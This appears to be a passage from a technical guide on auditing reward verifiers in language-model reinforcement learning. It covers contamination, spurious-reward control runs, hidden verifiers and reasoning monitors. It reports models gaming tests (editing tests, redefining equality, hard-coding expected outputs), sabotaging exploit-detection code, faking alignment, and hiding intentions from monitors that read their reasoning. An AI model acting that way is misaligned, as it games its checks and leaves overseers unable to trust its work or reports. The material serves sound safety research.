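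Filtered fine-tuning can use a check on the reasoning to remove responses from the dataset. *K-STaR* (Li and Zhang, 2026) compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with and without a reward model that scores individual steps. Adding the reward model raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 60.1% to 63.6% for Mistral-7B and from 63.9% to 67.5% for Llama-3-8B. Training such a reward model normally requires human labels for every step or many sampled continuations. The paper's own method needs neither, because it favours reasoning whose steps are common among responses with correct answers. It scored 70.4% and 72.3% on the same tests, but it would also favour a common shortcut over an unusual but sound argument.

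### Problems the model has already seen

If a problem and its solution were in the pretraining data, a model can earn the reward by recalling the answer. The verifier still grades the answer correctly, but the pass rate no longer measures the ability the developer wants to train. Rising scores on a leaked test set do not measure that ability either, for the same reason.

OpenAI looked for such leaks in SWE-bench Verified. It gave GPT-5 the description, reference fix and tests for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a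 parameter that appeared in the software's release notes but not in the task. A high pass rate on a task with unreasonable tests may therefore mean that the model has seen the answer.

A simpler check for mathematics is to change the numbers in the problems. If the teacher in the pencil problem buys 9 boxes instead of 7, the answer changes from 54 to 78 and the difficulty stays about the same. A model that does much better on the original problems than on the altered copies is probably relying on memory. GSM8K and MATH, which most comparisons of training methods use, have been public for years, so a developer should also test on problems written after the model's training data ends. Contamination can also make an uninformative reward look effective, which is one reason to run control rewards.

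### Results that should stop a run

None of these measurements has an established threshold, and the right one depends on how much harm a wrong response would do. False rejections alone are rarely a reason to stop. If they occur at random, a rate of 10% or 15% mostly slows training. They need fixing when they follow a pattern, such as one language or one way of writing fractions, because the model will learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejects.

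Four other results justify stopping before the first training step:

- The verifier accepts some kind of response without content more often than it accepts the model's ordinary responses to hard problems. Training will reinforce such a response whenever the model happens to write one. A low exposure buys time, but the cause is still there.
- Too many of the accepted responses to hard problems may be wrong. With a limit of 5%, say, the verifier in the invented audit fails, since its 24 errors in 200 give a 95% interval of 8% to 17%.
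- In some identifiable part of the data, such as one source or one type of answer, the two error rates add up to about 100% or more. The marks there carry no information or point the wrong way, and the developer should remove or relabel those problems.
- Reviewers find wrong answer keys or broken tests in more than a few per cent of the problems. They should start with the problems on which the verifier accepted none of the eight responses, where such errors collect.

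After a repair, the developer has to draw new responses and label them. The old sample can show that the known errors are gone, but not how many other errors remain.

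## Checking the training run and the trained model

A sample labelled before training includes only responses the model writes at the start. Training changes what the model writes, so during and after the run a developer also has to check where the gain came from and whether the model has begun to exploit the verifier.

### Training on an uninformative reward

A control run repeats the training with a reward that doesn't depend on correctness and keeps everything else the same. Shao, Li and colleagues showed why this is necessary in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under several rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

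| Reward | Which responses earn it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | those that match a wrong majority answer | 24.1 |
| Random | half of all responses, by coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | those with something in the answer box | 13.8 |

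Rewards assigned by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The result for rewarding incorrect answers is less certain, because Zhu and Kang checked supposedly wrong answer keys of this kind and found that some were right. The random, incorrect and format rewards mostly brought no improvement in Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse.

The gain from coin-flip rewards is hard to explain because the reward is independent of the response, so the expected first update is zero. Rewarding many correct responses doesn't explain the gain, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so penalises the unrewarded responses, which are just as likely to be correct.

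### Why would a coin flip help?

Shao, Li and colleagues suspect that random rewards strengthen useful habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time and the others 28% of the time. (One table in the paper gives 35% instead of 28%, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training on random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If every response contained code and 60.9% of them were correct, the score would rise by 11.5 points. The habit therefore explains about half of the gain from random rewards, unless code helps more on the problems the model had been answering without it. That may well be the case, since forcing the untrained model to begin by announcing a Python solution raised its score by 15.0 points.

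They propose that GRPO's clip strengthens such habits. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the probability ratio, the clip never blocks increases for a token that starts at a probability of 0.9, but it blocks further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. A rare token can reach either limit. Over several steps on one batch, random rewards therefore favour what the model was already likely to write.

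When Shao, Li and colleagues disabled the clip, or took only one step per batch so that it had no effect, code use and accuracy did not reliably rise. Some unclipped runs improved and others got worse. Chaudhry's random-reward run, which lowered accuracy, also took one step per batch.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite on the same model. Their unclipped runs often improved and their clipped runs sometimes declined. The clip never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clip's correction to it. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs because it compares typical sizes, and under random rewards the larger part averages to zero while the correction might not.

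The paper's own explanation for gains from random rewards is that the model was already strong. A Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before its training became unstable, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no meaningful progress when trained on harder competition problems. The paper supports its explanation by calculating how much advantage random rewards take away from correct responses. On average, they take away all of the advantage that accurate rewards would have given, however many responses are correct, so the calculation can't explain why strong models' scores rise, although it can explain why they fluctuate less.

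### Memory and unused ability

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) blame contaminated test data in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B had figures of 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the Qwen model's figures were 0% and 2%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues then trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly made the model worse.

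They also found that part of the gain on MATH-500 came from an artificially low starting score. The official chat template, the fixed text placed around each question, lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Training mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the network. As training on incorrect rewards continued, the model assigned higher probability to the answers to MATH-500 problems but lower probability to the full text. They then found neurons in the middle layers whose activity they could scale to strengthen or weaken the effect. On LiveMathBench, the few questions that improved were the same under correct, incorrect and random rewards, which suggests that the model had learned to present its answers better. Comparing which questions improve under each reward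 takes little extra work once the control runs are done.

Contamination is not the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on synthetic problems. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the model began training on higher-quality and task-focused data. They trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same coin-flip rewards, in 16 runs per combination.

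| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier | later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later | earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later | later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The two checkpoints learned different amounts from the same data, so response quality can't be the only cause. Mao and colleagues argue that the later checkpoint had abilities it did not yet use, and that even random updates could bring them out. In another experiment, they replaced the questions with random tokens. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached up to 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% without it.

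The best runs exaggerate the typical gain, however. In the second row, the 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and the best run accounts for 66.5 of those. The other 15 averaged about 0.4 points. A single control run could therefore have shown almost no effect or a huge one.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. A developer can use a control run without settling it, because under each of these explanations a benchmark score can rise without any information about correctness.

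### Designing the control

Shuffling the verifier's real marks within each group is a better control for GRPO than coin flips, which change how many groups contribute to the update. With eight responses per group, coin flips give mixed marks 99% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.1, accurate marks leave 43% of groups without an update because all eight responses are wrong. Shuffling keeps the number of accepted responses and the set of advantages the same for every prompt, but the advantages no longer depend on which responses are correct.

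Filtered fine-tuning needs a control run that trains on randomly chosen responses, with the same number per prompt as the verifier accepted. Costello and colleagues' run without a correctness filter was close to this, and its score rose by 3.2 points. For DPO, the developer can create a control by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs.

A format reward is a useful second control because it shows how much of the gain comes from learning to finish with a readable answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least exceed what a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples, achieves without training.

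Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the correct reward raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points. The trained model scored 14.1 points higher than the untrained model with the Python prompt and 7.7 points higher than the model trained with a coin-flip reward. The 7.7-point difference is the best estimate of what rewarding correctness contributed. But training with a control reward can lower a model's score, and subtracting that score then overstates the benefit. Chaudhry's model trained with the correct reward scored 31 points higher than the one trained with a random reward, but only 11.4 points higher than the untrained model. The fair comparison is with the highest-scoring alternative, averaged over several runs, on problems written after the model's training data ends. AIME 2025 meets that date condition. On it, *Spurious Rewards* reports that weak and spurious rewards changed the score by −0.4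 to 4.5 points and that correct rewards had a clear advantage.

### A verifier that training never uses

A control run measures how much correctness contributed to a gain, but it doesn't detect an exploit. To detect one, the developer needs a second verifier whose scores are never used to update the model, such as unit tests held back from training, a different judge, or people labelling a sample. A widening gap between the two verifiers' acceptance rates is evidence of an exploit.

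Random errors can't produce this pattern in a model that is improving. If the hidden verifier is accurate and the training verifier has false acceptance rate f and false rejection rate n, the gap at a true pass rate of ρ is

training acceptance − hidden acceptance = f − (f + n)ρ.

The training verifier's acceptance rate minus the hidden verifier's falls as the pass rate ρ rises. With a false-positive rate f = 0.05 and a false-negative rate n = 0.1, the training verifier accepts 0.5 percentage points more than the hidden one at ρ = 0.3, and 7 points fewer at ρ = 0.8. If this gap grows while the training reward rises, the training verifier's errors have changed, most likely because the model is exploiting it.

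Both verifiers should mark the same responses, because comparing their marks on each response reveals an exploit much earlier than watching the hidden score. In the exploit growth model, the true success rate falls only from 29.7% to 27.0% in two rounds, which is within the noise for samples of 500 responses. Over the same rounds, the share of responses that the training verifier accepts and the hidden one rejects grows from 1% to 10%, an increase of more than six times the standard error of the difference.

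Someone then has to read the responses on which the verifiers disagree, because the gap can also widen when the hidden verifier rejects more correct answers as they become more complicated, as one of Huang and colleagues' verifiers did with stronger models. The hidden verifier may also accept the same meaningless symbols as the training verifier, in which case no gap appears. The two verifiers should therefore work differently, for example with a language model in training and hand labels in the audit.

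The hidden verifier also becomes less useful each time the developer acts on its scores. Choosing the checkpoint with the best hidden score, or adjusting the reward until the gap between the two verifiers closes, selects for responses that pass both checks, even if they are wrong. The developer can guard against this by keeping a small set of hand-labelled responses that nobody looks at until the end.

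### Tasks without an honest solution

The hidden verifier has to judge ordinary tasks correctly, which is difficult for software. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that no honest response can pass. Its programming tasks come from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with tests that a language model changed to contradict the description. In some tasks, one expected value is wrong, and in others, two tests require different results for the same input. The model being tested is instructed to follow the description and to stop if the tests are flawed, so any pass is a violation.

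Each altered SWE-bench task was kept only if both the original fix and the unchanged program failed its tests. This removed 8.8% of the tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. Without this check, an honest solution could still have passed some of the tasks.

GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value, it passed 2.9%. The models used four kinds of exploit:

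- They edited the tests, which the instructions forbade.
- They redefined what "equal" means, so that every comparison succeeded.
- They counted the calls to a function and returned different results for the same input.
- They recognised the test inputs and returned the expected values for those alone.

Anthropic's Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used all four.

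The rates depended heavily on the setup. The table shows GPT-5 on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of the loosest | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a looser one | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass every test. Since it could not do both, some of the 92% may come from the model following the second instruction. The strict prompt removes this ambiguity, so the 54% on SWE-bench is hard to explain as a misunderstanding. Letting models submit again after a failed attempt raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests brought it close to zero, but the models also solved fewer normal tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss,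 but it only stopped models from editing the tests.

In an audit of a training run, the change in the rate matters more than the absolute rate. The developer should test the model on the same impossible tasks, with the same prompt, before training, at checkpoints during the run and after training. The training program must never reward a pass on these tasks, because that would teach the model the exploit the audit is meant to detect.

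The developer can apply the same idea to mathematics by removing information needed to solve a problem. Without the number of boxes, the pencil problem has no answer, so a judge that accepts one is wrong. A match with a wrong stored answer is less conclusive, because it can result from a genuine mistake. The developer therefore has to compare the trained model's match rate with that of the untrained model.

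A low exploit rate covers only the exploits that these tasks make possible. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of remedies for exploiting, therefore compares models trained in an environment with a known loophole to a baseline model trained in the same environment without the loophole. A remedy succeeds only if the resulting model exploits no more often than the baseline and performs no worse. The performance condition matters because a model that stops solving tasks also stops exploiting them.

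Exploits distort evaluation as well as training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours or at more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. These figures differ by a factor of more than 23, far more than most differences between training methods. A score for such a model therefore means little unless it is reported with the rule for scoring cheating.

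### Are clean labels enough?

Suppose the developer finds every exploit and removes it from the training data. The trained model can still exploit more than before, as Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They used programming problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong, so a response could either solve the problem or make a special case for the faulty test. The procedure had three steps:

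1. The model wrote responses under a system prompt that encouraged exploiting the tests.
2. A language model and a hand check removed every response that did so.
3. The model trained on the remaining honest responses, with the encouraging prompt deleted.

The training set contained only 146 responses, and the hand check caught two or three exploits that the language model had missed. Nevertheless, the trained model exploited tests more often than it had before training, even on problems from the training distribution.

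Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning in the responses. The final programs were honest, but the encouraging prompt had made the model think about passing tests more than usual. About half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest programs.

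An invented example shows how this could raise the rate. Suppose 20% of a model's ordinary responses reason about the tests, and 30% of those end in an exploit, compared with 5% of the others. The overall exploit rate is 10%. If training raises the share of such reasoning to 50% and changes nothing else, the rate becomes 17.5%. Training on honest programs should also make exploits less likely after any kind of reasoning, and an exact fit to the data would eliminate them. The experiment implies that the change in reasoning had the stronger effect. One possible reason is that the model already tended to write honest programs, so training on them changed little, while the style of reasoning was new.

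Deleting the prompt, like using STaR's hints, breaks the identity between filtered fine-tuning and the policy gradient. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning uses the same prompt for sampling and training, so it doesn't have this mismatch, and the experiment isn't evidence that it increases exploiting. But the identity doesn't rule out an increase. It guarantees that a small step increases the share of honest successes on the training prompts, and exploits could become more common at the same time if honest failures become rarer.

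Anyone who samples with one prompt and trains with another should therefore measure exploiting before and after training, even if the labels are clean. Azarbal later used this mismatch to counter misbehaviour. The model writes responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains on them under a prompt that tolerates it, so that it learns to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour.

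### Effects beyond the training tasks

Exploits matter more if they change how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using programming environments from the company's own training. The researchers gave a pre-trained model knowledge of exploits, either through additional training documents or in the prompt, then trained it by reinforcement learning on environments they knew to be vulnerable. One exploit ended the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

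The model learned to exploit the tests, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in situations unrelated to the tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to be aligned with its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such exploits, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

After ordinary safety training on chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved as an agent. Preventing the exploits also prevented the wider effects, and safety training worked better when it covered more varied situations. A third remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable. This reduced misaligned behaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the model still exploited the tests in more than 99% of cases. It probably worked because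 the model no longer learned to associate the exploit with breaking its developers' rules.

The researchers supplied the knowledge of exploits and chose vulnerable environments, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often this happens by itself. It does show that a developer who has found an exploit can't assume the damage is limited to the affected tasks. The audit therefore has to test the final model's general behavior, including on agentic tasks, because the chat tests alone missed the problem.

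Inoculation prompting and the perfect-labels experiment both support the conclusion that the result of training on filtered answers depends on the prompt and the reasoning in the training data, as well as on the marks. With inoculation prompting, a model trained on exploits mostly kept its good conduct elsewhere. In the perfect-labels experiment, a model exploited more after training on honest programs.

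### Reading the model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and this text can reveal an exploit that isn't visible in the final answer. Zhong and colleagues used language models to look for cheating in transcripts of the impossible tasks. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Reading transcripts is therefore a useful way to find exploits, but finding none doesn't reliably show that there are none.

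Reading a few responses can also miss a pattern that is clear in the whole set. When one of the perfect-labels researchers sampled ten reasoning traces, two looked suspicious, one was borderline and seven seemed innocent. The developer should count how often the accepted responses mention tests, graders or expected outputs, and compare that rate with the rate in the untrained model's ordinary responses.

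The model's reasoning also becomes less useful as evidence if the reward depends on it. Suppose 10% of accepted responses contain an exploit, and half of those announce it in their reasoning. Filtering out the announced exploits reduces the share of exploits to 5.3%, but none of the remaining exploits are announced. By the policy-gradient identity, this filter acts as a reward for not mentioning the exploit. A monitor that caught half of the exploits before training might catch almost none afterwards.

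In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning about exploits. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept using exploits. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that it does not show automated graders its models' reasoning, which keeps that reasoning useful as evidence.

This practice conflicts with methods that reward sound reasoning, such as Jia and colleagues' judge. Such a reward can reduce the number of unsupported answers, but it also trains the model to write reasoning that convinces the judge. A compromise is to score only the parts of a response that a user would see as the solution and leave any private reasoning unscored. If a monitor finds an exploit in the private reasoning, the developer can fix the verifier or the task and sample new responses. This removes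 the reward for the exploit whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

### What each method leaves behind

The amount that an auditor can reconstruct after a run depends on the training method.

| Method | Record of the training | What to examine first | What the record can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | the accepted responses | accepted responses to hard problems | rejected responses, unless the program saved them |
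| DPO | pairs of a preferred and a dispreferred response | pairs that a second check would reverse, and very similar pairs | responses outside the pairs that became more likely |
| GRPO and PPO | all sampled responses with their marks and advantages, if the program logged them | responses with the largest positive advantages | responses between checkpoints, if the program logged only a sample |

Filtered fine-tuning is the easiest to inspect. Each round has a fixed dataset of ordinary text, and training pushes the model towards writing every response in it. An auditor can search the dataset for an exploit, delete the responses that use it and train again from the original model. In Chaudhry's study, the whole dataset came from one model, while the GRPO responses came from 300 successive versions of that model, and the wrong responses also affected the result.

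The auditor can also use the accepted set to measure how far the model has moved. Comparing the old and new models' token probabilities on these responses gives the chi-squared divergence, which in Russo's theorem equals the relative gain of an exact round to first order. This requires no new responses or marks. A value near zero means that the round achieved little.

However, the theorem concerns acceptance by the verifier, which can rise while correctness falls. In the exploit growth model, the divergence between strategies after the first round is 0.05, which correctly predicts a 5% relative rise in the acceptance rate, but the true success rate falls. With an imperfect fit, a large divergence may also mean that the model has memorised the batch. The divergence can be used to detect an ineffective round, but the hidden verifier is needed to check whether an effective round was good.

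A person can read DPO's pairs just as easily, and can confirm or reverse the preference in each one. But the pairs don't show what the model writes after training. In one of Razin and colleagues' experiments, "Yes" became more likely although no pair contained it. An audit of DPO therefore needs new responses from the trained model, and it should track the probability of the preferred responses as well as the margin between preferred and rejected ones.

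With GRPO and PPO, the evidence exists only if the program saves it. For every response, the log should contain the full text, the mark, the version of the verifier, the advantage and the checkpoint that generated it. PPO's advantages differ from token to token, so the log should record one for each token. At 4,096 responses per iteration, as in Xiong and colleagues' runs, 300 iterations produce about 1.2 million responses. Nobody can read them all, but a reviewer can use the advantages to choose where to start. In GRPO, the largest advantages belong to responses that were the only accepted one in their group, and a newly discovered exploit is most likely to appear among them.

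Removing the effect of a bad response is harder after on-policy training, because every later response came from a model that had already learned from it. Deleting the response from the log doesn't change the model, so the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared, repair the verifier and repeat the rest of the run. The problem is milder in repeated filtered fine-tuning. Restarting each round from the original model, as Singh and colleagues did, removes the earlier updates, but the new training responses still come from a model that may have learned the exploit. In both cases, frequent checkpoints limit how much of the run the developer has to repeat.
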